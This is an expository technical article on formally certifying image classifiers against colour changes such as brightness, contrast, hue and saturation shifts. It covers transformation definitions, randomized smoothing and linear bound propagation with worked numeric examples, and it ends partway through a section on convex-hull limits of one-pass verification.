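# Verifying and certifying image classifiers against brightness, contrast, hue and saturation changes

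## What a robustness guarantee for colour changes says

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", to a picture. Many classifiers change their label when the picture's brightness, contrast, hue (the position of its colours on the colour wheel) or saturation (how vivid they are) changes, even though a person still sees the same object. Robustness certification aims to rule out such errors by proof, since testing can miss them. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's label for one picture stays the same at every setting in a stated range, such as all brightness shifts up to 40% either way.

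### Pictures, classifiers and test collections

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, $x$. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 1,024 pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, so $x$ has 3,072 numbers. Each lies between 0 (none of that colour) and 1 (full strength). The classifier is a function $h$ that takes $x$ and returns a label. It is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants come from training on labelled examples. The network computes a score for every possible label, and $h(x)$ is the label with the highest score.

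A parametric colour transformation is a function $\phi(x, a)$ that changes the whole picture according to one or a few numbers $a$. The simplest case is a brightness shift, $\phi(x, b) = x + b$, which adds the same number $b$ to all 3,072 values. With $b = 0.2$, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.7. A hue change takes more arithmetic but also has one parameter, an angle. Changing brightness and contrast together takes two parameters.

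Researchers measure their methods on a few public collections of labelled pictures:

- MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels.
- GTSRB holds over 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their brightness varies so widely that the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) could use the dark signs for training and the bright ones for testing.
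- ImageNet, in its standard version, holds about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

### Searching for a setting that fails

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong even though its meaning hasn't changed. Most research on such examples concerns norm-bounded perturbations, where the attacker may change every value in the picture separately as long as the total change stays below a limit $\epsilon$. The usual measure of total change is the Euclidean distance, or $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All pictures within distance $\epsilon$ of the original picture $x$ form a ball around it.

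Colour attacks restrict the kind of change made to a picture rather than its distance from the original. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced this approach with attacks that shift the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amount. These attacks have so few parameters that the attacker needs little skill. The simplest attack in *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) draws 100 settings at random from the permitted range, applies each to the picture, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels any of the 100 versions. *TSS* also tests an attack that draws more often near the ends of the range, where errors seemed more likely, and one that moves step by step towards settings that increase the classifier's error.

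Their target was an ImageNet classifier trained without any defence. On 500 unaltered test pictures it was right 74.4% of the time. Under random brightness shifts between −0.4 and 0.4, that fell to 19.6%. (The running text of the paper has 21.8%, which its detailed results attach to the step-by-step search. Drawing near the ends of the range did the most damage and left 18.4%.)

Newer classifiers look more robust, though the evidence is weaker. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers by applying a single random colour change to each ImageNet image. For the six classifiers with results reported by type of change, a brightness shift of up to 0.7 in either direction caused errors on between 5.5% and 15% of the images that the classifier had originally got right. A random hue shift caused errors on 7.7% to 16.1%,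 while contrast and saturation changes caused fewer. Testing one random change per image measures how often such a change causes an error. An attacker who can try a hundred settings and keep the worst will cause more errors, but these figures don't show how many more.

### What a certificate adds to a failed attack

If a hundred random settings all leave the label unchanged, the classifier may be safe across the range, or the search may have missed a setting that changes the label. Li and colleagues repeated a random brightness attack on the same undefended classifier with different numbers of tries per picture. The share of pictures that seemed to withstand the attack was 31.6% with 10 tries, 26.6% with 20, 21.6% with 50 and 19.6% with 100. When the search covered brightness and contrast together, the share fell from 20.8% with 10 tries to 1.2% with 100, so stopping at 10 would have greatly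 overstated the classifier's robustness.

A finer search does not prove that a classifier is robust if the parameter can take any real value. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who rotates a picture through a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90°. Even if the label stays the same at 30° and at the next angle, 30.00009°, an angle between them may change it. The same is true of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast.

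A certificate covers the settings in between as well. Let $S$ be the parameter range, the set of settings over which someone wants a guarantee. The goal is to show that

$$h(x) = h(\phi(x, a)) \quad \text{for every } a \in S.$$

Let $c$ be the label of the unaltered picture. The equation holds if $c$ scores higher than every other label at every setting in $S$. So it is enough to find a lower bound on the smallest lead $c$ has over any other label in $S$, and check that it is above zero. One can also look for the largest range over which the lead stays positive, which gives each picture its own certified range.

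Proofs of this kind are either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate holds with certainty, but producing one requires working through the inside of the network, and the computation needed rises steeply with the network's size. A probabilistic certificate comes from randomized smoothing, which replaces the ordinary network with a smoothed classifier that returns the most frequent answer over many randomly altered copies of the picture. Nobody can compute those frequencies exactly, so the method estimates them from a sample and allows for sampling error. Li and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance of error for each picture, which means an average of at most 0.5 false certificates over 500 test pictures. This error can come only from the sampling. If the estimate is sound, the guarantee covers every setting in the range, including any that an attacker picks.

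Smoothing works on large networks because it uses only their predictions, but it needs many predictions for each image. According to *RRISE* (2026), the standard procedure for pixel noise takes up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image, or more than 1,500 GPU hours for the 50,000-image validation set.

The equation above does not include the true label, so a classifier that labels every picture "cat" satisfies it for any range. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate over the stated range. It should be reported with clean accuracy and empirical robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a particular attack has searched the range.

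Certified accuracy can underestimate the share of safe pictures, since a method may fail to find a proof for a picture that is safe. Empirical robust accuracy can overestimate it, since an attack may miss a setting that fools the classifier. The true share lies between the two figures if both refer to the same classifier and transformation. For a smoothed ImageNet classifier under brightness shifts of up to 0.4, Li and colleagues report 72.2% clean, 70.4% empirical and 70.0% certified accuracy, which leaves two of 500 pictures undecided.

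### Why guarantees against small pixel changes do not help

Certificates against norm-bounded perturbations are older and far more common than certificates for colour. If a picture had a certificate for a large enough ball, every brightened or darkened version would lie inside it and no separate theory of colour would be necessary. The arithmetic rules this out. A shift of $b$ changes each of $d$ values by the same amount, so it moves the picture a distance of

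$$\sqrt{d \cdot b^2} = |b|\sqrt{d}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture and a shift of 0.4 that is $0.4 \times \sqrt{3072}$, about 22. For an ImageNet picture it is $0.4 \times \sqrt{150528}$, about 155. (Software that cuts values off at 0 and 1 shortens the distance somewhat for very dark or very bright pictures.)

Pixel-noise methods certify much smaller balls. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares several recent methods, with results only up to a radius of 2.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2.0 for ImageNet.

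| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Values per picture | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Distance moved by a brightness shift of 0.4 | 22 | 155 |
| Largest radius in the comparison by Sun and colleagues | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Certified accuracy there, for methods that certify anything | 1.8–3.1% | 15.6–25.2% |
| Brightness shift that fits inside that radius | 0.045 | 0.005 |

The last row follows from dividing the radius by $\sqrt{d}$. On ImageNet the certified ball allows a shift of up to 0.005, slightly more than one of the 256 levels an ordinary image file uses for each colour. Methods that shape the noise differently for each pixel certify more pictures at such radii, but the radii are still far too small. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports results up to a radius of 2.25 on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy is 65%, and up to 3.5 on ImageNet,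 where it is 38%.

Adding enough pixel noise to certify a radius of 22 would obscure the image. Smoothing with pixel noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ certifies a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is a lower bound on how often the top label comes up and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the 10,000 samples and 0.1% error probability that Sun and colleagues use, $p$ cannot exceed about 0.9993 even if all the samples agree, so the radius is at most about $3.2\,\sigma$. A radius of 22 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of about 7 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

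Better methods also cannot remove the obstacle that large balls around pictures of different classes overlap. The distance from a photograph to a flat grey picture, in which every value is 0.5, is $\sqrt{d}$ times the typical (root-mean-square) deviation of the photograph's values from 0.5. For most photographs that deviation is well under 0.4, so the flat grey picture lies inside the ball of radius 22 around most CIFAR-10 pictures and the ball of radius 155 around most ImageNet pictures. A certificate for such a ball around a cat would require the classifier to label flat grey "cat", and one around a truck would require it to answer "truck", so no classifier that can tell the two pictures apart could have both certificates.

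### Why one or two parameters make proof feasible

Requiring robustness over the whole ball is too strict because the ball includes every kind of change to the 3,072 values, and almost none of these are brightness changes. The brightness shifts of one picture form a straight line segment in the space of pictures. For shifts of up to 0.4 either way on CIFAR-10, the segment is about 44 units long. It does not include flat grey unless the original picture was flat. Hue changes form a curve, and varying two parameters gives a surface, but these are also thin sets compared with a ball.

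Mohapatra and colleagues use this by placing the colour transformation in front of the network and treating the two as a single function of $a$, with the picture $x$ held fixed. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this reduces the number of inputs from 3,072 to one or two. With the same verification tools, they certified ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than when they first translated the colour change into a pixel distance. Splitting the parameter range into pieces and verifying each piece separately enlarged the ranges by a further 100% to 300%. Splitting depends on having few parameters. A hundred pieces per parameter make 100 small problems for brightness alone and 10,000 for brightness with contrast, but halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 picture would make $2^{3072}$ problems, a number with 925 digits. Smoothing benefits similarly, because it can use random brightness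 shifts, which leave the object visible, instead of independent noise in every pixel.

Even with a single parameter $b$, a network's scores can rise and fall many times as $b$ moves across its range, and the label may change and change back within a very short interval. The proof therefore needs either bounds that hold over whole intervals or a smoothed classifier whose answer cannot change so abruptly.

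The larger range comes with a narrower guarantee, because a brightness certificate covers only the line segment. If a picture becomes brighter and also slightly blurred, noisy or tilted, it is no longer on the segment, and the certificate does not apply unless the transformation $\phi$ included those changes.

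## Writing down the transformation and its range

A certificate covers only the images that the transformation $\phi$ produces over the parameter range $S$, so both need an exact definition before any proof can start. The words "brightness" and "contrast" are too loose, because papers and software libraries use them for different formulas. A single brown pixel with red at 0.6, green at 0.4 and blue at 0.2, written $(0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$, is enough to show the differences. On the 0 to 255 scale that image files use, these values are 153, 102 and 51.

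### Brightness, contrast and gamma

A brightness shift, $x + b$, does not change the differences between pixel values, whereas a contrast change multiplies them by a factor. There are three common ways to write a contrast change.

Mohapatra and colleagues use $(1+c)x + b$. A negative $c$ lowers the contrast. It also darkens the picture if $b = 0$, since every value moves towards 0.

In their smoothing proofs, Li and colleagues write $e^k(x+b)$, which adds $b$ before multiplying by $e^k$. The factor $e^k$ is positive for any $k$, and applying two contrast changes in a row adds their values of $k$. These properties make it easy to draw $k$ from a normal distribution.

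Image libraries often scale about a mean instead: $\mu + f(x - \mu)$. A value equal to $\mu$ doesn't change, and the others move towards it if the factor $f$ is below 1. If $\mu$ is the picture's own mean, the average brightness stays the same. Libraries differ in which mean they use. TensorFlow, a library for neural networks, computes a separate mean for each colour channel. The image-processing library Kornia and the older Python library PIL can both use the mean of the picture's grey version, according to Kornia's documentation, *Adjustment*. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) set $\mu$ to 0.2585 for every picture when testing a prototype Airbus classifier that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people in small grey pictures. With a constant $\mu$, a picture darker than $\mu$ becomes brighter as its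 contrast falls.

Gamma correction raises each value to a power, $x^\gamma$. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, note that it looks like a change in brightness. But it keeps 0 and 1 fixed and moves only the values between them, so no value can leave the allowed range. An exponent above 1 darkens the image and one below 1 brightens it. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their exponents, so $\gamma = 0.5$ undoes $\gamma = 2$. A range that treats darkening and brightening equally therefore runs from $1/g$ to $g$, such as 0.5 to 2 rather than 0.5 to 1.5.

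| Change | Formula | Setting | $(0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $x + b$ | $b = 0.4$ | (1.00, 0.80, 0.60) |
| Contrast by multiplying | $(1+c)x$ | $c = -0.4$ | (0.36, 0.24, 0.12) |
| Contrast, then brightness | $(1+c)x + b$ | $c = -0.4$, $b = 0.4$ | (0.76, 0.64, 0.52) |
| Brightness, then contrast | $e^k(x+b)$ | $k = \ln 0.6$, $b = 0.4$ | (0.60, 0.48, 0.36) |
| Contrast about a mean of 0.5 | $\mu + f(x-\mu)$ | $f = 0.6$ | (0.56, 0.44, 0.32) |
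| Contrast about 0.2585 | $\mu + f(x-\mu)$ | $f = 0.6$ | (0.46, 0.34, 0.22) |
| Gamma | $x^\gamma$ | $\gamma = 2$ | (0.36, 0.16, 0.04) |

Five of the seven rows multiply by 0.6 at some point, and they give five different colours.

### Converting one contrast formula into another

All three contrast formulas multiply by one number and add another, so a setting in one of them has an equivalent in the others. Multiplying out $e^k(x + b')$ gives $e^k x + e^k b'$, which equals $(1+c)x + b$ when

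$$k = \ln(1+c), \qquad b' = \frac{b}{1+c}.$$

For $c = -0.4$ and $b = 0.4$, this gives $k = \ln 0.6 \approx -0.511$ and $b' = 0.4/0.6 \approx 0.667$. The red value of the brown pixel is then $0.6 \times (0.6 + 0.667) = 0.76$, which matches the table. Scaling by $f$ about a mean $\mu$ is equivalent to setting $c = f - 1$ and $b = (1-f)\mu$.

Ranges are harder to convert than single settings. Li and colleagues prove their results in the exponential form but report their ranges in terms of $(1+c)x + b$. Suppose $c$ and $b$ can each take any value from −0.4 to 0.4, forming a square in the plane of the two parameters. In the exponential form, $k$ then runs from −0.511 to 0.336, and the range of $b'$ depends on $k$. At the lowest contrast, $b'$ can lie between −0.667 and 0.667, but at the highest it can only lie between −0.286 and 0.286. A proof for all $k$ and $b'$ between −0.4 and 0.4 would cover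 a different set. It would leave out the setting converted above and include a factor of 1.49 with an added constant of 0.60, which is well outside the square.

Scaling about a mean $\mu$ by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 adds a constant of size at most $0.4\mu$, which is never more than 0.4. A certificate for the whole square therefore also covers this kind of contrast change, whatever the mean, if out-of-range values are treated the same way. It does not cover TensorFlow's version for colour pictures, which adds a different constant to each colour channel.

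### Hue, saturation and lightness

HSL is a way of describing a colour by its hue, saturation and lightness instead of its red, green and blue values. Let $M$ be the largest of the three values and $m$ the smallest. Then

$$l = \frac{M+m}{2}, \qquad d = M - m, \qquad s = \frac{d}{1-|2l-1|}.$$

The lightness $l$ runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The spread $d$ is zero for greys, and the saturation $s$ is $d$ divided by the largest spread possible at that lightness. The brown pixel has $M = 0.6$ and $m = 0.2$, so $l = 0.4$, $d = 0.4$ and $s = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$.

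Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Mohapatra and colleagues rescale it to a number $h$ that runs from 0 to 6. If red is the largest value, $h = (G-B)/d$, plus 6 if the result is negative. If green is the largest, $h = 2 + (B-R)/d$, and if blue is the largest, $h = 4 + (R-G)/d$. The brown pixel has $h = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, or 30°, which is the hue of orange because brown is a dark orange.

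Shifting the hue by $\epsilon_h$ changes it to $h' = (h + \epsilon_h) \bmod 6$ and leaves $m$ and $d$ unchanged. Each channel of the new colour is $m + d\,q$, where $q$ is given in the table below, with $V = 1 - |(h' \bmod 2) - 1|$.

| $h'$ | $q$ for red | $q$ for green | $q$ for blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | $V$ | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | $V$ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | $V$ |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | $V$ | 1 |
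| 4 to 5 | $V$ | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 0 | $V$ |

A shift of one unit takes the brown pixel to $h' = 1.5$, where $V = 0.5$, and gives $(0.4, 0.6, 0.2)$, an olive green. Within each sixth of the wheel, only one channel changes, and it changes linearly, so the formula fits easily into a neural network built from piecewise-linear units.

A saturation change computes $s' = s + \epsilon_s$, limited to between 0 and 1, and moves each channel towards or away from the lightness:

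$$x \mapsto l + (x - l)\,\frac{s'}{s}.$$

With $\epsilon_s = 0.25$ the brown pixel becomes $(0.7, 0.4, 0.1)$. A lightness change computes $l' = l + \epsilon_l$, with the same limits, and then

$$x \mapsto l' + (x - l)\,\frac{1-|2l'-1|}{1-|2l-1|}.$$

With $\epsilon_l = 0.4$ the result is $(0.9, 0.8, 0.7)$, while a brightness shift of the same size gave $(1.0, 0.8, 0.6)$. The lightness formula brings the three values closer together as they approach white, so none exceeds 1. The saturation formula divides by zero for every grey pixel, and the lightness formula does so for pure black and pure white, so software needs a separate rule for those pixels.

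Many libraries instead use HSV, which replaces lightness with the value $v = M$ and defines saturation as $d/M$. The brown pixel has a value of 0.6 and a saturation of 0.67, compared with 0.5 in HSL. The two saturations can move in opposite directions. A brightness shift of 0.4 turns the brown into a pale orange, raising its HSL saturation to 1 and lowering its HSV saturation to 0.4.

HSL and HSV define hue identically, and a hue shift leaves $M$ and $m$ unchanged in both, so their hue certificates are directly comparable. Their saturation certificates are not, because removing all saturation turns the brown pixel into a grey of 0.4 in HSL and 0.6 in HSV. PIL blends the picture with its grey version, a weighted average of the channels, which is about 0.44 for this pixel. Libraries also tend to multiply the saturation by a factor, as Kornia does, whereas Mohapatra and colleagues add to it.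 Adding changes the saturation of pale and vivid pixels by the same amount until they reach a limit, but multiplying hardly changes the pale ones.

### Units, order and the meaning of "within 40%"

A brightness shift of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale is $0.4 \times 255 = 102$ levels on the 0-to-255 scale, which *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses. A contrast factor is the same number on either scale. Gamma correction, $x^\gamma$, works only on values between 0 and 1. Many networks also subtract a mean from their input and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.225, a shift of 0.4 becomes $0.4 / 0.225 = 1.78$.

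One unit on the 0-to-6 hue scale is 60°, so a hue shift of 0.5 is 30° for Mohapatra and colleagues. The same value is about 29° in Kornia, which uses radians, and 180° in PyTorch's *adjust_hue*, which uses full turns.

"Within 40%" is just as ambiguous. Li and colleagues mean that $b$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4. In ColorJitter, a PyTorch tool for randomly altering pictures, a brightness setting of 0.4 means a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, and PIL's brightness function multiplies the picture by such a factor. Pei and colleagues call that multiplication contrast, and Kornia offers it under both names.

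The next table shows what these readings do to a pixel value of 0.4, before any clipping.

| What varies by 40% | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Added constant $b$ | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Factor, from 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Exponent $k$, from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Factor about a mean of 0.2585 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| $c$ and $b$ together in $(1+c)x + b$ | −0.16 | 0.96 |

A certificate for the added constant does not imply one for the factor, even though the constant looks like the most demanding of the single-parameter definitions. The two produce different images, because adding a constant turns black into dark grey and multiplying by a factor leaves it black.

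It also matters whether two parameters vary together. Separate certificates for brightness and contrast cover only the settings where one of the two is zero, which form a cross in the plane. A joint certificate covers an area, whose shape needs to be stated. Requiring $\sqrt{c^2 + b^2} \le 0.4$ gives a disc that fills 79% of the square where $|c|$ and $|b|$ are each at most 0.4, and leaves out the corners, where both changes are strongest. One parameter's range can be much narrower than the other's. For example, Mohapatra and colleagues certify brightness changes combined with contrast changes of at most 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05.

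Reversing the order of brightness and contrast is equivalent to changing their range, because the conversion formulas turn one order into the other. Most other pairs of adjustments can't be converted this way. For example, squaring the brown pixel's values and then shifting its hue by 60° gives $(0.24, 0.36, 0.04)$, while the reverse order gives $(0.16, 0.36, 0.04)$. The ColorJitter code in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._color* picks the four adjustments by number, one after another, so their order can differ between calls. A certificate for one fixed order therefore does not cover everything ColorJitter can produce.

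### Choosing the range

If a range is wide enough, it includes images that the classifier ought to fail on. At $c = -1$ and $b = 0$, every picture is black. Pei and colleagues list brightness shifts from −255 to 255 levels, and both extremes erase the picture completely. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) limits the parameters because such extreme settings are rarely relevant.

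The outer limit of the range is the point where people stop recognising the object. A brightness shift preserves all detail until pixel values reach 0 or 1, but if the software clips, a shift of $b = 0.4$ turns everything originally above 0.6 white. Lower contrast compresses detail evenly. Elboher and colleagues tested brightness shifts of up to 0.5 and contrast factors as low as 0.1, which squeezes a picture that used all 256 levels into about 26. Li and colleagues use 50% for MNIST, where light digits on a dark background can lose a lot of contrast and stay legible, and 40% for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These are round numbers, and showing people the altered pictures and recording where they stop naming the object correctly would give a firmer limit.

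Cameras and lighting set a different limit, which may be narrower or wider. Elboher and colleagues point out that brightness and contrast depend on weather, time of day and scenery, which nobody can list in full. Some of the variation is predictable from how cameras work. Most image files store roughly the $1/2.2$ power of the light that reached the sensor, so doubling the exposure multiplies the stored values by about $2^{1/2.2} \approx 1.37$. A factor between 0.6 and 1.4 thus corresponds to between about a third of the original light and twice as much. Haze and stray light also brighten the dark parts, which is closer to adding a constant. A developer could photograph the same scenes under the expected conditions, fit $c$ and $b$ to each pair of pictures, and choose a range that covers the fitted values. The remaining error would show how far the real change departs from the formula.

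Hue needs the most care, because colour may be part of what the label means. On German roads, a number in a red ring is a maximum speed and a number on a blue disc is a minimum speed. For a small network trained on the GTSRB traffic signs, Mohapatra and colleagues certify an average hue shift of 2.31 units, or about 139°, against one randomly chosen wrong label per picture, which is more than enough to turn red into green. Insensitivity to hue is defensible for a stop sign, which would still have its shape and lettering if it were green, but it would be a serious fault for a traffic light.

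The hue range that can be certified is also limited when colour decides the label. Suppose two pictures with different labels differ only by a hue angle $\theta$. Shifting each halfway towards the other produces the same picture, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot be certified on both for shifts of up to $\theta/2$ in either direction. Red and yellow are 60° apart, so if two pictures of a lamp have different labels and differ only by this shift, any range certified for both must stay below 30° in either direction.

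### What a robustness claim must state

- The formula, including which mean it uses if it scales about one, and the setting that leaves the picture unchanged.
- The units: pixel values from 0 to 1 or 0 to 255, hue in degrees, radians or turns, and whether the change comes before the network rescales its input.
- The order of the changes, if there is more than one.
- The colour space for saturation and lightness, with the rule for grey, black and white pixels.
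- Whether values outside the allowed range are clipped, after which step, and whether the result is rounded to 256 levels. Mohapatra and colleagues clip after changing brightness and contrast, while Li and colleagues do not.
- The range of every parameter, whether the parameters vary jointly or one at a time, and the shape of a joint range.
- What has to stay the same. Usually it is the label, but Pei and colleagues also use a weaker condition, under which the new label only has to be among the top $k$ for the original picture.

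A complete claim might read: "For every $c$ and $b$ between −0.4 and 0.4, in any combination, the classifier gives $\min(\max((1+c)x + b,\, 0),\, 1)$ the same label as $x$, where $x$ has values from 0 to 1 before normalisation and there is no rounding."

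## Encoding the colour change in the network and propagating bounds

A deterministic certificate needs a lower bound on the original label's lead over every other label, valid across the whole parameter range. Bound propagation computes this bound by passing lower and upper limits on the network's values from layer to layer. These limits always contain the true values but may be wider than necessary, so a positive bound proves that the label stays the same across the range, but a negative bound does not prove that it changes.

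### Intervals and the lost link between pixels

Most image classifiers alternate two operations. First, each unit (neuron) in a layer multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights and sums the products and a constant. Then a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces this sum $z$ with $\max(0, z)$, so negative sums become 0.

The form of bound propagation that needs the least computation keeps one interval for each value. The lower bound of a weighted sum is calculated from the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight, and the upper bound from the opposite ends. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of the resulting interval. This method needs about as much computation as two ordinary predictions, but it treats the inputs as if each could vary independently.

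A picture with two pixels, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.45$, illustrates the problem. Suppose the correct label's lead is $x_1 - x_2 + 0.1$, which is 0.15 for the unaltered picture. A brightness shift of up to $t$ in either direction moves each pixel by at most $t$. If the pixels can move independently, the worst case darkens the first and brightens the second, leaving a lead of $0.15 - 2t$, which is positive only when $t$ is below 0.075.

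No brightness shift does this, since the same $b$ applies to both pixels. Keeping $b$ in the formula gives

$$(0.5 + b) - (0.45 + b) + 0.1 = 0.15,$$

so the label is safe for every shift. Clipping doesn't change the verdict, because the lead never falls below 0.1, its value when both pixels are black or both are white.

### Straight lines in place of intervals

To keep the link through a whole network, a verifier has to carry expressions in $b$ past the ReLUs. Suppose a sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$ the ReLU changes nothing, and if $u \le 0$ its output is 0. When the interval includes both signs, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

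$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In this linear relaxation, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line may have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines from the last layer back to the first gives a bound of the form $p\,b + q$ on the lead. Over an interval of $b$, this bound is lowest at one of the ends.

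Now give the two-pixel network some ReLUs, so that the lead is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.4) + 0.1$, and let $b$ run from −0.2 to 0.2. The first sum is $0.1 + b$, between −0.1 and 0.3. The second is $0.05 + b$, between −0.15 and 0.25. The upper line for the second ReLU works out as $0.625\,(b + 0.2)$, so

$$\text{lead} \;\ge\; \alpha\,(0.1 + b) - 0.625\,(b + 0.2) + 0.1.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the bound falls to exactly 0 at $b = -0.2$, which isn't enough for a proof. Setting $\alpha = 0.625$ cancels the shift and gives a proof, because the bound is then 0.0375 everywhere.

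| Method | Lower bound on the lead |
|---|---|
| Intervals, whole range | −0.15 |
| Lines, whole range, $\alpha = 1$ | 0 |
| Lines, whole range, $\alpha = 0.625$ | 0.0375 |
| Intervals, range cut into four equal pieces | 0.05 |
| Lines, range cut in two at $b = 0$, best $\alpha$ | 0.075 |
| True minimum | 0.1 |

Splitting the range helps because each sum then extends less far to either side of the bend. For $b$ above 0, neither sum can be negative, so the lines are exact. Even plain intervals succeed once the pieces are narrow, because two pixels can then move only slightly relative to each other.

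### The semantic perturbation layer

Standard verifiers take a network and a range for each of its inputs. Semantify-NN, by Mohapatra and colleagues, puts a colour problem into that form by building the colour formula out of network components. These components make up a semantic perturbation layer, which takes the parameters of the colour change as input and outputs the altered image.

For brightness and contrast, the layer first computes $x_i c + b + x_i$ for each pixel value $x_i$. The weight on $c$ is the pixel value itself, the weight on $b$ is 1, and the constant is the pixel value again. The picture has thus become part of the weights, and every test picture needs its own extended network. Clipping then takes two ReLUs for each value:

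$$\min(\max(z, 0), 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1).$$

For $z = 1.2$ this gives $1.2 - 0.2 = 1$, and for $z = -0.1$ it gives 0. A value of 0.5 shifted by up to 0.4 stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so both ReLUs are exact. A value of 0.9 under the same shift can exceed 1, so the lines that bound the ReLU introduce some slack at the first layer.

Hue fits just as well, because each colour channel is piecewise linear in the new hue $h'$. Write $\sigma_i$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(h' - i)$. Then the factors $q$ for the three channels are

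$$q_R = 1 - \sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_4 - \sigma_5,$$
$$q_G = \sigma_0 - \sigma_1 - \sigma_3 + \sigma_4,$$
$$q_B = \sigma_2 - \sigma_3 - \sigma_5 + \sigma_6.$$

At $h' = 1.5$ the expressions equal 0.5, 1 and 0, which reproduces the olive green that the brown pixel became after a 60° shift. They hold for $h'$ between 0 and 6. A pixel whose hue passes red, where the scale starts again, needs extra terms that repeat the pattern.

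Saturation requires only the clipping formula, applied to $s'$. Lightness uses it too, along with the factor $1 - |2l' - 1|$, which for a new lightness $l'$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2l') - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2l' - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2l' - 2).$$

(The ReLU expression that Mohapatra and colleagues print here equals one minus this. For a lightness of 0.4 it gives 0.2, where their own definition gives 0.8, so anyone writing the code should start from the definition.)

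The formula need not be piecewise linear, as long as it can be bounded by one line above and one below. Gamma correction would qualify, although Mohapatra and colleagues did not test it. For a fixed pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, the curve $x^\gamma$ is convex in $\gamma$, so the line joining its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it.

### Explicit and implicit splitting

Mohapatra and colleagues use the term "explicit splitting" for running the verifier separately on each piece of the parameter range. The running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces, but they found that a few were enough for hue, saturation and lightness.

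Pixel noise involves thousands of inputs, so verifiers split on neurons instead, as Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) explain in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*. Splitting on a ReLU neuron creates two subproblems, one where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative, and the ReLU is linear in each.

Rotation is harder than colour because one pixel's influence on another is zero at most angles and then rises and falls within a very small range. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that explicit splitting alone would take about 40,000 pieces. They therefore added implicit splitting, which works in three steps:

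1. Cut the range into pieces and compute each neuron's interval on every piece.
2. For each neuron, merge these intervals by taking the lowest low end and the highest high end.
3. Build one pair of lines per neuron from the merged interval and use it for all the pieces.

Constructing the lines for the whole network, the computationally intensive step, happens once instead of once per piece. On a convolutional MNIST network, ten implicit pieces raised the average certified rotation from 0.17° to 0.65°. Using 100 implicit pieces inside each explicit piece of 0.5° raised it to 43.3°, compared with 48.0° for a grid attack. The colour results below use only explicit splitting.

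### Why one pass cannot cover a wide hue range

Implicit splitting cannot entirely replace explicit splitting because of a theorem that Mohapatra and colleagues prove about all verifiers of this type. The convex hull of a set of pictures contains every weighted average of those pictures, taken pixel by pixel. If a verifier certifies the set in one pass, with one pair of lines per neuron, then the network gives the same label to every picture in the convex hull.

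The proof starts with the first layer, where each neuron's sum for a blend is the average of its sums for the original pictures, weighted as in the blend. The sum therefore stays within the interval where the neuron's lines are valid. The same argument applies to each later layer. After the last layer, the verifier has a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on every other label's score. Because these bounds are linear in the pixel values, if the lower bound exceeds the upper bounds for every picture in the set, it also does so for any weighted average of those pictures.

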